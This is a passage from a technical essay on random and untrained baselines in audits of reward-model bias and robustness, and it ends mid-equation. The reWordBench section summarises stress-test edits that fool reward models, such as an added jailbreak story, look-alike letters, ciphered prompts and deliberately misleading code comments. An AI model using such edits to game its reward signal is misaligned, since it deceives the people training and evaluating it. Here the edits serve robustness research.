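Pooling different kinds of text can hide a preference in the same way. The reward models in the prefix study preferred "I am a woman." to no prefix on the Reddit data, but preferred no prefix on data from the AI company Anthropic, where a machine wrote the responses. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a statement of identity looks out of place in a machine's answer. Averaging the results from the two datasets would make the preference look weaker than it is in either.

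Mire and colleagues found that all 17 of their reward models scored the standard English versions of the *RewardBench* responses higher than the translated versions, with effects of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets, the effects ranged from −0.65 to +0.34. These average only −0.07 because positive and negative effects partly cancel, but their average absolute value is 0.21, about ten times what random scores would give. Two of the models had effects of −0.03 and −0.01 on the human-written pairs, so an audit that used only those pairs would have cleared both, even though their effects on the translated responses were 0.93 and 0.61.

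It is hard to say which set is the better guide. The translation rules can produce unnatural sentences, and a reward model might score those lower for reasons unrelated to dialect. The tweets are natural, but they aren't answers to prompts, which is what reward models are trained to score.

Averages over different audits have the same weakness. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten language models and averaged the signed results of eight. American models averaged +0.03 and Chinese models +0.02, where positive values favour men or match a stereotype. The study concluded that the two groups were similar within a margin of 0.1, but warned that this conclusion fails at a margin of 0.08. The average would be close to 0 if all eight results were unbiased, but also if four favoured men and four favoured women by similar amounts. A model that answered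 at random would also fall well within the margin.

### A signed average that omits the harmful part

Reporting both signed and absolute score changes shows when increases and decreases cancel out. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used a Skywork reward model to score identical responses to pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. They kept only requests for which the description should not matter, such as cooking instructions.

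| Prompts compared | Bias score | Deviation | Share of responses scoring higher with the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and black | +0.243 | 0.508 | 69.0% |
| Male and female | +0.236 | 0.437 | 73.8% |
| Random scores | about 0 | a third of the range | 50% |

The bias score is 48% of the deviation for race and 54% for gender. These ratios would be near 0% for random scores and 100% if every change went in the same direction. The reward model clearly scores the white and male prompts higher on average, but many individual changes go in the opposite direction.

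Demir and colleagues also compared responses by the prompt they were written for. The reward model scored responses written for the white version 0.331 higher with the white prompt than with the black one. For responses written for the black version, the gap was 0.153. The average of the two, 0.24, is a general preference for the white prompt. Half the difference, 0.09, is the bonus each response gets under the prompt it was written for. The equivalent bonus for gender is 0.15.

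This bonus does not appear in the bias score, because it raises the gap for half of the responses and lowers it for the other half, but it is the part that affects training. Demir and colleagues trained a language model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. A preference for the white prompt adds the same amount to every response in a comparison, so it has no effect. The bonus does have an effect, because it rewards the language model for writing differently for each group. In their experiments, ordinary GRPO training made the language model more helpful but also widened the differences between groups.

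### Reward models that disagree about users

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) varied the description of the user's state of mind. They derived six psychological profiles from Reddit posts, including "distressed-vulnerable" (anxious and insecure) and "driven-assertive" (confident and ambitious). GPT-4o wrote one response to each of 127 questions without seeing a profile. Three reward models then scored every response with each profile and with no profile.

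Adding the distressed profile raised ArmoRM's scores by 0.76 standard deviations but lowered those of a DeBERTa-based model by 1.08 and a Skywork model by 1.12. Random scores would typically produce an effect of about 0.1 in either direction, so each model's scores shift consistently in this test rather than at random. An auditor who averaged ArmoRM and the DeBERTa model would find an effect of only −0.16, because their opposite shifts mostly cancel.

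Harry and colleagues conclude that training with ArmoRM would teach a language model to prioritise vulnerable users, and that training with Skywork would do the reverse. The evidence is weak. ArmoRM scored responses higher with all six profiles, and the other two models scored them lower with all six, so most of the effect comes from adding any profile to the prompt. A change that applies equally to every response has no effect on GRPO or best-of-N selection, as with the general preference for white prompts. The study scored only one response per question with each profile, so it could not measure whether the profile changed which response ranked highest.

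Comparing one profile with another removes the effect of adding a profile. ArmoRM's effect was 0.45 higher for the distressed user than for the driven one. The DeBERTa model's was 0.03 higher, and Skywork's was 0.10 lower. The models still disagree, but much less than they appear to in the original figures.

The effect of the profiles also depended on the type of question. On 50 personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend, which profile was used, if any, explained between 22% and 60% of the variance in a model's scores. On 77 questions from international opinion surveys, it explained between 3% and 23%. Random scores would give about 2% on the dilemmas and 1% on the survey questions. ArmoRM's 3% on the survey questions is close enough to the random figure that an auditor using only those questions might have judged the model nearly neutral, although the profiles explained 22%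 of its variance on the dilemmas.

### Telling three kinds of low bias score apart

A bias score near 0 can mean that the model has no preference, that its scores are random, or that it has preferences that cancel out. Four further measurements can distinguish these cases.

| Measurement | No preference | Random scores | Cancelling preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | close to 0 | 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 | well above 0 |
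| Accuracy | well above chance if the model is any good | chance | can be high |
| Average gap by subgroup | close to 0 in each | 0 in each, apart from sampling error | clearly positive in some, negative in others |
| Scoring the same text again | same score | new score, if the model draws afresh | same score |

The deviation is the easiest measure to add because it uses the same scores as the bias score. If it is small compared with the spread of the model's scores, there is little difference to cancel out in the bias score. The auditor still needs to measure accuracy to rule out a constant reward model.

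One remedy in the prefix study produced something close to a genuine absence of preference. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training example, added randomly chosen prefixes to the responses and left the human judgements unchanged. A reward model trained on these examples had almost no preference between the man and woman prefixes and was about as accurate as before, though it still favoured responses without a prefix.

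*Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) uses the term "vacuous neutrality" for language models that look fair only because they lack competence. One of its checks shuffles the answers among the letters A, B and C and counts how often the model picks each letter. A model that always picks A fails this check, but one that guesses at random passes, since it picks each letter a third of the time. The check is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, which the study also measures. Demir and colleagues started from a similar language model, which treated the groups alike but was unhelpful.

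Overall accuracy cannot reveal preferences that cancel out, because a model can rank responses well and still favour different groups on different topics. Detecting them requires results by subgroup. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports a reward model's accuracy on questions about 48 demographic groups, each with three possible answers. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than chance, on questions about East Asian people, and 62.5% on questions about people with cerebral palsy. Some spread is inevitable with so many groups, so the study used a chi-squared test to measure how much the groups differed overall. Random scores would produce a test statistic of 47 on average and exceed 64 only 5% of the time. The result was 81.9, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, though the most extreme accuracies may simply reflect small groups.

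Auditors should choose the subgroups before looking at the scores, or check them on new texts, where real preferences should keep their direction.

Scoring the same text twice detects a model that draws a new random score each time. It doesn't detect a model that computes its score from a hash of the text, or a trained model that reacts unpredictably to small changes in wording, because both give the same text the same score every time. To detect either, the auditor has to reword the text without changing the group or the meaning. If this rewording changes the scores as much as changing the group does, the large gaps between groups mostly reflect sensitivity to wording.

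A model that passes all four checks may still show a preference when the test format changes. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 language models to divide $10,000 among people who needed money. When the claimants differed only in race or gender, the typical model split the money equally every time, as a constant scorer would. When their circumstances also differed, making the comparison less obvious, the typical model split it equally in 2% of cases for race and 28% for gender, and the differences between groups were three to four times as large.

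## Ranking benchmarks and the meaning of chance accuracy

Ranking benchmarks report a reward model's accuracy. Anyone can calculate the accuracy that random scores would achieve, so these benchmarks have a random-reward baseline even if nobody runs one. A model that scores well above chance must be getting some information from the text. Results near or below chance are harder to interpret.

### Two responses or four

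*RewardBench* pairs each prompt with one better and one worse response, so random scores are right 50% of the time. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues used one correct and three wrong responses in five of the six subject areas, which lowers chance accuracy in those areas to 25%. Three independent comparisons would all favor the correct response only 12.5% of the time, but these comparisons share the correct response's score, so a high random score tends to win all three.

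Malik and colleagues wanted the lower baseline of 25% to leave more room for improvement and to make low scores on hard subjects more reliable. One of those subjects has 160 prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Random scoring on these prompts would give an accuracy between 18% and 32% about 95% of the time. With two responses per prompt, the range would be 42% to 58%. Lowering the baseline from 50% to 25% increases the distance from chance to a perfect score from 50 points to 75 and slightly reduces the noise, so the same number of prompts separates good models from random ones about 1.7 times as clearly.

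Some trained models scored close to chance. Two reward models built on a 7B Qwen model scored 31.9% on the precise instructions, at the edge of the random range, although they scored 69.1% and 60.6% on factual questions.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on *RewardBench*. At least part of that gap comes from lower chance accuracy, since the accuracy of random scoring would drop by at least 25 points. The skill score from the climate study corrects for this. Applied to accuracy, it is the model's accuracy minus chance accuracy, divided by 100% minus chance accuracy.

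One of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained got 85.9% on the old benchmark and 68.0% on the new one. If chance is 50% on the old benchmark and about 21% on the new one, the model's skill, meaning the fraction of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy that it closed, fell from 0.72 to 0.60. The new benchmark is harder for this model, but the lower baseline also explains part of the drop in accuracy. If its skill had stayed at 0.72, the model would have got about 78% on the new benchmark, a drop of 8 points instead of 18.

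### Questions with several right answers

Chance accuracy on *RewardBench 2* as a whole is about 21%, rather than 25%, because of its sixth subject area, Ties. One Ties prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. The score for this area combines two requirements: every correct answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the correct and wrong answers must exceed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. A model that gives "red" 0.9, "green" 0.7 and "brown" 0.6 meets the first requirement but not the second, because the gap between red and green is 0.2 and the gap between green and brown is only 0.1.

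Random scores would almost never meet either requirement. With seven correct and seven wrong answers, they would have a 1 in 3,432 chance of meeting the first. According to code documentation from the Allen Institute for AI, some Ties prompts have more than 20 responses. The final result is a plain average of the six areas, so five areas at 25% and one near 0% give about 21%.

*RewardBench 2* also has a rule for equal scores, which matters for language models that rate each response from 1 to 10. If the correct response ties with one other for the top rating, the model gets half a point, and a four-way tie earns a quarter. A model that rated everything 5 would get 25% outside the Ties area, the same as random scores. It would get 0% under the stricter rule in *RewardBench*.

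### How far edits lower accuracy

Wu and colleagues built *reWordBench* by editing *RewardBench* comparisons in 28 ways. Some edits follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. A third group targets code, mathematics or safety prompts. The researchers tested ten leading models, seven that output a score and three language models that choose between two responses.

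This table shows accuracy before and after six of the edits for four of the models.

| Edit | GRM 8B | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Self-taught evaluator 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around everything | 92% → 92% | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 92% → 92% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 51% | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 91% → 59% |
| Prompt in a cipher | 92% → 28% | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% | 92% → 78% |
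| Jailbreak story added to the prompt | 89% → 39% | 91% → 87% | 87% → 47% | 91% → 12% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 96% → 88% | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 98% → 94% |
| "# bad" after correct code, "# good" after wrong code | 96% → 32% | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 98% → 63% |

Eighteen of the 28 edits changed which of the seven scoring models was most accurate. On some sets of comparisons, though, several models started within a point of one another, so a small change was enough to reorder them.

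How much a drop in accuracy matters depends on how far above chance the model started. The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way lost 15 points on ordinary chat comparisons and 17 on difficult ones. On the ordinary comparisons, it started at 93.6% and kept about two-thirds of its margin over the 50% expected by chance. On the difficult ones, it fell from 70.6% to 54.1% and lost four-fifths of its margin.

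A version trained to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response started lower on the difficult comparisons, at 66.4%, but fell only to 57.7%. It lost about half of its margin over the 50% expected by chance and ended as the more accurate of the two.

### Accuracy below chance

Look-alike letters and misleading comments lower accuracy in different ways. The letters look normal to a person, but a language model receives different character codes, so it loses much of the information in the text. This pulls accuracy towards 50%, and all four models in the table scored between 51% and 59%. Misleading comments give the model false information, which can push accuracy well below 50%. This happened to eight of the ten models, and the lowest scored 10%.

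Random scores cannot plausibly produce a result that low. Over $M$ independent comparisons, the probability that their accuracy is at least $\delta$ below one half satisfies

$$P\big(\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} - \delta\big) \le e^{-2M\delta^2}.$$

For an accuracy of 10% on 100 comparisons, the bound is about 1 in 80 trillion. To be wrong nine times out of ten, a model has to detect some difference between the responses and consistently prefer the wrong one. Here the difference was the comments. When "# bad" followed every line of both programs, nine of the ten models kept an accuracy of 88% or higher.

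Small shortfalls need more caution. The 47% in the prefix experiment was within the random range. *reWordBench* has 280 combinations of model and edit, so if all ten models scored at random, about seven results would fall below the usual 95% range. In fact, more than 20 were below 50%, many of them far below, and most came from two code edits that Wu and colleagues had designed to mislead.

The cipher result for GRM 8B is more puzzling. Accuracy fell to 28%, and to 19% with a less common cipher, even though the edit changed only the prompt and gave no hint about which response was better. An unreadable prompt should have pulled accuracy towards 50%. The model may have relied on a general preference that happened to favour the wrong responses. For example, a model that cannot detect that a request is dangerous might score a detailed answer above a refusal.

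Malik and colleagues deliberately trained below-chance reward models by flipping GPT-4o's preferences between responses in the training data. The worst model's accuracy on *RewardBench* was 21.9%. Reversing the sign of its scores would raise its accuracy to 78.1%, assuming no ties. Four reward models trained on the same collection of preferences without the flips got between 78.4% and 78.8%. The flipped model had apparently learned about as much as they had, but it tended to give the worse response the higher score.

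Another of the deliberately weak models scored close to chance on both benchmarks, at 54.2% and 22.1%. Malik and colleagues used this model and the worst one, which scored well below chance, to train a language model that started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Training with the near-chance reward model barely changed that average, with a best result of 54.2. The best result with the worst reward model was only 38.0, while good reward models raised the average to about 60.

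### Chance accuracy from a model that is not random

A model can also score at chance on one test and well above it on another. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested reward models built on the 7B version of LLaMA, an early open language model. They searched four datasets for pairs of instructions with similar wording but different answers. One pair consists of an instruction to name the primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and an instruction to name those in additive models (red, green and blue).

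They then measured two kinds of consistency. For response consistency, the reward model is given one instruction and must score that instruction's answer above the other instruction's answer. For instruction consistency, it is given one answer and must score that answer higher with its own instruction than with the other.

| Scorer | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary comparisons |
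|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| Reward model trained on similar pairs | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| Humans | 82.8% | 81.7% | – |

The study includes a random-reward row for the two consistency tests. The 50% chance accuracy for ordinary comparisons follows from there being two responses. The human figures come from a majority vote by three of the researchers on 100 examples.

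The standard reward model got 75.6% on ordinary comparisons, so it was not scoring at random, even though its 49.4% on instruction consistency looks like chance. Shen and colleagues expected instruction consistency to be lower, because the usual training loss does not constrain how scores for different instructions compare.

That does not explain the 53.6%, where both answers are paired with the same instruction. The model probably judged the answers mostly on general quality. Both answers in a pair are good answers to some instruction, so a model that ignored the one it was given could not tell which answer fits. If it always preferred the answer about cyan, magenta and yellow, it would be right on the subtractive question and wrong on the additive one, scoring 50% across the two. The same model could do well on ordinary comparisons, where the worse response is often just badly written.

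Near-chance consistency in a reward model also affected the chatbot trained with it. When Shen and colleagues trained a chatbot with a reward model that had been trained on similar pairs, human raters scored its answers 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for a chatbot trained with the standard reward model. The two reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

### A random baseline close to zero

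Some robustness tests require a model to give the same answer every time, which changes the chance level. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each model answered every question in 24 versions, which differed in wording, number of worked examples, amount of random noise and sampling temperature. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers matched.

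Their random baseline is not a coin-tosser. It is an imaginary model that has the real model's accuracy $p$ but makes its errors independently in each version. With $k$ answer options and $n$ versions, the probability that all the answers match is

$$p^n + (k-1)\left(\frac{1-p}{k-1}\right)^n,$$

if the wrong options are equally likely. The first term is the chance that every answer is right, and the second is the chance that they all agree on the same wrong option. The table applies this formula to a few cases.

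| Scorer | 2 versions | 5 versions | 24 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random, four options | 25% | 0.4% | practically 0% |
| Guesses at random, two options | 50% | 6% | practically 0% |
| Right 78% of the time, two options | 66% | 29% | 0.3% |
| Right 97% of the time, two options | 94% | 86% | 48% |

The models correctly classified 95% to 97% of the film reviews in IMDB as positive or negative, and the baseline was between 33% and 54%. On four other datasets, the baseline was approximately zero. The number of options explains little of this difference, because one of the four, *RewardBench*, also has two options. The models were right at most 78% of the time there, and 0.78 to the power of 24 is about 0.003.

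The number of options matters more when there are only a few versions, as the first column shows. The baseline also depends heavily on the pass threshold. If a model with 78% accuracy had to give the same answer in only 20 of the 24 versions, the baseline would rise from 0.3% to 37%.

All the models beat this baseline, including on IMDB, where they were robust on 81% to 94% of reviews. But the baseline is easy to beat, because real models tend to answer the same questions correctly every time, so their errors are not independent. A model that always chose the first of two options would give 24 matching answers to every question and score 100% for robustness with about 50% accuracy.

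Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness, and suggested that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. One of their own comparisons is evidence against that suggestion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so they had nearly the same baseline, about 23%. But the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

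### Testing whether an edit lowers confidence

A random-reward row in a results table cannot show whether an edit made a particular model worse. A model that falls from 95% to 90% is still far above chance, but the fall could be a real effect of the edit or sampling noise. *Reward Auditor*, the method from Zang and colleagues that flips signs at random, tests directly whether the effect is real.

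Suppose a reward model has a confidence of 0.95 in the better response in each of six comparisons, and an edit lowers these confidences by 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.02, 0.08 and −0.01 (a slight rise). All six stay above 0.5, so accuracy is 100% before and after. The drops add up to 0.44. If the edit had no systematic effect, each change would have been equally likely to go the other way, which gives 64 equally likely combinations of signs. Only two of them total 0.44 or more, so the $p$-value is 2/64, or about 3%, and the test would detect a loss of confidence that does not show up in accuracy.

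With hundreds of comparisons there are too many combinations to list, so the program draws $B$ of them at random and counts the number $c$ whose test statistic is at least as large as the real one. The $p$-value is then

$$\hat p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

Adding 1 to both counts prevents the program from reporting a probability of zero just because it drew too few combinations.

The test builds its null distribution from the model's own score changes, so the more a model's confidence varies, the larger a drop must be for the model to fail. A random reward model's results could not be used to set this threshold, because its confidence varies by a different amount.

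The method also reports an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. In the six comparisons it is about 1.0, which is large. With thousands of comparisons, even a trivial drop can be statistically significant, so the user needs the effect size as well as the significance result.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang and colleagues ran 260 tests on chat comparisons, with 26 reward models and ten edits. A 5% threshold would produce about 13 significant drops even if no edit had any effect. To limit the expected share of such false alarms among the reported drops, they use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The basic procedure sorts the $L$ $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one, in position $k$, that is no larger than $0.05k/L$, and reports that result and all those before it. Their version adjusts the thresholds for groups of edits in which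 real effects seem more common.

Translating the responses into another language significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, while adding quotation marks and similar formatting to the prompt did so for only two. Quotation marks also barely affected accuracy in *reWordBench*.

Zang and colleagues then checked whether these results predicted training outcomes. They took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and trained two language models with each, one on clean data and one on data with similar edits. GPT-5 compared each pair's responses. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the language model trained on edited data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing only low-risk and high-risk models probably made the correlation stronger than it would be across all 26.

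## An untrained image score as an alternative to random rewards

Developers sometimes adjust an image repeatedly to raise its reward-model score. This requires calculating how the score responds to small changes in the image, and random scores do not respond to them. Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, therefore used a different control, a formula called Incompression that measures fine detail and has no training data. They optimised images with five trained scores and with Incompression, then checked whether the people in the images had changed race or gender or become more sexualised.

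### Steering an image through its starting noise

A text-to-image generator starts from a long list of random numbers, called noise, and turns it into a picture that fits a prompt. Different noise gives a different picture. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, leave the generator unchanged and adjust the noise. Their program generates an image, scores it, and calculates how the score would change if each number in the noise changed slightly. It then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that raises the score. After repeating this for a fixed number of steps, it keeps the highest-scoring image. The update is

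$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_{z}\big[\lambda R(x,p) + K(z)\big] \text{ at } z = z_t, \qquad x = G(z,p),$$

where $z_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $G$ the generator, $p$ the prompt, $x$ the image, $R$ the reward model and $\eta$ the step size. The gradient, $\nabla$, lists how fast the bracket changes with each number in the noise. The term $K$ keeps the noise close to its usual overall size, because unusual noise can produce bad images. A negative $\lambda$ reverses the process and lowers the score.

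The method improves images. With the generator SD-Turbo, it raised a benchmark score for giving objects the right colours from 0.55 to 0.78. Eyring and colleagues combined four reward models, partly to keep the program from exploiting the flaws of any one. Magid and colleagues used each score alone and ran 100 steps instead of 50, so their experiment probably produced larger side effects than ordinary use would.

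### How Incompression works

Incompression borrows its method from JPEG compression. It converts the image to grey, cuts it into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely chequered. The 43 finest patterns count as detail. If $d$ is the strength of one of them in a block, the formula gives it

$$s = \sigma\big(50\,(|d| - 0.02)\big),$$

which is close to 1 when the pattern is clearly present. The average over all blocks and fine patterns is the detail score, $S$.

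The Incompression control uses the same generator, optimiser and starting noise as the trained scores. If a person's apparent race changes under Incompression, the cause could be the generator's own tendencies or a labelling error, but it cannot be preferences that a reward model learned from data.

The pressure to change the image is only roughly the same for each score. The program shortens any gradient longer than 0.1, which stops a score with large units from pushing much harder than the others, but it does not lengthen short gradients. Incompression's gradient can be very short when the image already has strong detail, because $s$ changes about 2,000 times as fast at $|d| = 0.02$ as at $|d| = 0.2$. Magid and colleagues do not report how far each score moved the noise, which would show whether the pressure was comparable.

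*Bias at the End of the Score* also contradicts itself about the direction of the reward. Its main text describes Incompression as maximising fine detail, but its supplement defines the reward as $1 - S$, which is higher for images with less detail. Copies of the ReNO code, such as one on Hugging Face, treat every reward as a loss to minimise. This might explain the contradiction, because minimising $1 - S$ would maximise detail. Either way, the race and gender experiment included runs with a negative $\lambda$, so its results cover both directions.

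### Changes in perceived race and gender

Magid and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 occupations without mentioning race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". For each combination of occupation, gender and one of four races, they searched for noise that would make the generator draw, say, a Black woman from the neutral prompt. The search often failed. Of the 1,800 starting images, their classifier labelled 1,114 White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino.

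The classifier used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It compared each image with photographs of real people who had reported their own race and gender, and assigned it to the most similar group. The researchers labelled every image before and after optimisation.

Of the five trained scores, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS were trained on human judgements of generated images. CLIP, used here as a reward, measures how well an image fits its prompt, and the LAION Aesthetic score predicts visual appeal without using the prompt. The table gives the percentage of images in each starting group whose label changed.

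| Score | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | White to another race | Female to male | Male to female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 0.9 | 16.2 | 12.6 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 3.3 | 38.6 | 9.6 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 13.4 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 21.6 | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| Aesthetic | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
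| Incompression | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| Incompression, negative λ | 10.9 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Optimising for HPS or ImageReward changed the label of more than 80% of Black subjects to White, about eight times the rate under Incompression. The generator and the optimiser alone cannot plausibly explain this difference.

The control matters more for PickScore. PickScore changed an average of 21.0% of the three non-White groups to White, close to Incompression's 19.6%, and it also changed more than twice as many White subjects to another race. Without the control, a reader might conclude from the 21.0% that PickScore favours White subjects.

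If the four groups had started with equal numbers, 25% of the subjects would have been White. At the rates in the table, optimisation would raise that share to 92% with HPS, 81% with ImageReward, 49% with CLIP, 35% with PickScore and 31% with the Aesthetic score. Incompression, the control, would raise it to 37%, so only HPS, ImageReward and CLIP would raise it more than the control does.

The rise under Incompression is probably a form of regression to the mean. The researchers had searched for unusual noise that made the generator draw people it rarely draws from a neutral prompt. Almost any disturbance could return the image to the generator's usual output. Labelling errors may add to the effect, especially for the small Latino group.

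The control weakens the apparent finding that HPS shifts gender from female to male, but not the same finding for ImageReward and CLIP. HPS changed 16.2% of women to men, but also 12.6% of men to women, so it mostly made gender less stable. ImageReward and CLIP changed far more women to men than the reverse, and both did so at rates well above the control's 8.8%.

Incompression does not control for the classifier's dependence on CLIP. HPS and PickScore were fine-tuned from versions of CLIP, so optimising them could move an image towards the classifier's "White" group without changing its appearance as much as the label suggests. This cannot fully explain the shift towards "White", because ImageReward uses a different model, BLIP, and had almost as large an effect as HPS. In a separate test without optimisation, HPS and ImageReward also ranked White subjects highest among matched images that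 differed mainly in race and gender.

### Sexualised content

The second experiment used prompts that specified the person's gender, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The 504 prompts combined two genders with six optional races and 35 optional activities or settings. A classifier sorted each image into one of four levels of sexual or otherwise unsafe content, and Magid and colleagues counted everything above the lowest level as NSFW (not safe for work). They also measured skin exposure, the share of the visible person that is bare skin below the face.

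PickScore caused the largest increases. Averaged over three generators, it raised the NSFW rate by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. It increased skin exposure 2.3 times as much for women as for men. ImageReward and the Aesthetic score also raised the NSFW rate more for women than for men when the generator was SD-Turbo.

The paper shows the results for Incompression and the other scores only as bars in a chart, without printed values. The 12-point gap between women and men under PickScore includes any gap that the generator and optimiser would have produced anyway. If Incompression raised the rate by 2 points for both, subtracting the control would leave the whole gap. If it raised the rate by 5 points for women and 1 for men, 8 points would remain. The chart supports the claim that PickScore had the strongest effect, but a precise estimate requires the exact values.

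### Why random numbers would not work here

A random reward model draws its score independently of the image, so changing the noise has no systematic effect on the score. The score's gradient is therefore zero, and the reward term drops out of the update, leaving only $K$, which adjusts the overall size of the noise.

That adjustment would barely change the image, because SD-Turbo's noise for a 512 × 512 image contains 16,384 numbers, and the square root of the sum of their squares is usually already within 1% of 128. After 100 steps, the program would choose the highest random score from 100 nearly identical images. The rates in the table would all be close to zero, which would look like perfect stability but would not measure how much optimisation itself disturbs an image.

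Computing the random number from a hash of the image would not help either, because the hash changes unpredictably when the image changes and so gives the optimiser no direction to follow.

Random scores can still be a useful control when the program only selects images. The code on Hugging Face has an option that samples fresh noise at every step and keeps the highest-scoring image. With random scores, this would return an ordinary image from the generator, so repeating it would show which people the generator depicts by default. Random rewards can also be used for reinforcement learning in language models, because those algorithms don't need the score's gradient.

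A tester could keep the optimisation pressure but remove the reward's preference by replacing its gradient with a fixed random direction. The direction would have to stay fixed because 100 equal steps in independent random directions typically end only 10 step lengths from the start. This control would disturb the image without favouring detail, colour or any other property the tester had chosen.

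### Whether a preference for detail is neutral

Magid and colleagues call Incompression demographically neutral but concede that it may have unintended biases towards certain visual features. A formula can have such biases without having learned from data. For example, Eyring and colleagues demonstrated their method with a score that rewards one colour and penalises the other two, and *Reward Modelling*, part of the documentation for the DRLX software library, includes a score for blueness. Neither score would be a sensible control in a study of skin colour.

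Incompression depends on brightness because its threshold is fixed. Halving an image's brightness halves the strength of every pattern in it. A texture with strength 0.03 in the original image scores 0.62 there and 0.44 in the darker one. The optimiser could therefore raise the detail score by brightening a face. It could also add a beard, curlier hair or a patterned shirt, depending on what the generator associates with detail.

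The runs with negative $\lambda$ partly test these worries. If more detail made people look White, less detail should have had the opposite effect. Reversing the direction lowered the average rate of change to White from 19.6% to 10.5%, and the rate of change from White to another race from 9.7% to 5.4%. Both rates fell by almost half, as they would if the reversed run changed the images less. Detail seems to have had little consistent effect on perceived race.

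The results for gender are less reassuring. With positive $\lambda$, Incompression changed about 77 women to men and 29 men to women. If each of those 106 changes were equally likely to go either way, between 43 and 63 would be from women to men about 95% of the time. The images are not fully independent, since many share an occupation and a generator, but the imbalance is large. With negative $\lambda$, 34 women became men and 23 men became women. If a preference for detail had caused the shift toward men, changing the sign of $\lambda$ should have reversed it, so much of the shift probably comes from the generator's tendency to draw men in certain jobs.

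The trained scores may also respond partly to detail. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025) found that preference models built on CLIP and BLIP give unduly low scores to richly detailed images. HPS might therefore be smoothing faces and changing perceived race as a side effect. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because neither direction of Incompression changed more than 15% of Asian subjects or 10.4% of Black subjects to White.

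Trained models are riskier as neutral controls. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used CLIP and the Aesthetic score as controls because neither had learned from the kind of preference data they were auditing. They edited 40 facial traits separately in 100 photographs, at four random strengths each, and correlated edit strength with the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the five preference models, at 0.49 to 0.68.

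The controls' correlations with the traits were weaker, but not negligible. The Aesthetic score's strongest correlation was 0.37, with blond hair, and CLIP's was −0.33, with heavy makeup. With 400 images per trait, the strongest of the 40 correlations would be about 0.12 if the scores were random. Random scores do work as a baseline in this design, because the researchers made the edits themselves and needed no gradient from the reward model.

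For optimisation, a tester could approximate random rewards with an untrained neural network with random weights. Its score changes with the image, so it has a gradient, but which images score highly is arbitrary. Repeating the experiment with 20 such networks would give a null distribution for changes in perceived race and gender. The tester could also compare Incompression's result with this distribution.

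## Training language models on random rewards

Random rewards are no use for optimising images step by step, but researchers can use them to train language models with reinforcement learning. Each response gets a reward drawn without regard to its content. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised one language model's accuracy on a mathematics test by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones, even though random rewards should on average teach a model nothing. That expectation makes them seem an ideal control, because if a real reward raises accuracy by 10 points and a random one by 0, the gain can be attributed to the real reward.

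Most experiments of this kind replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. The random version chooses 1 or 0 by coin flip.

### Why the expected update is zero

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a language model with parameters $\theta$ writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward, $E[r]$. If the reward is independent of the response, then

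$$\begin{aligned}
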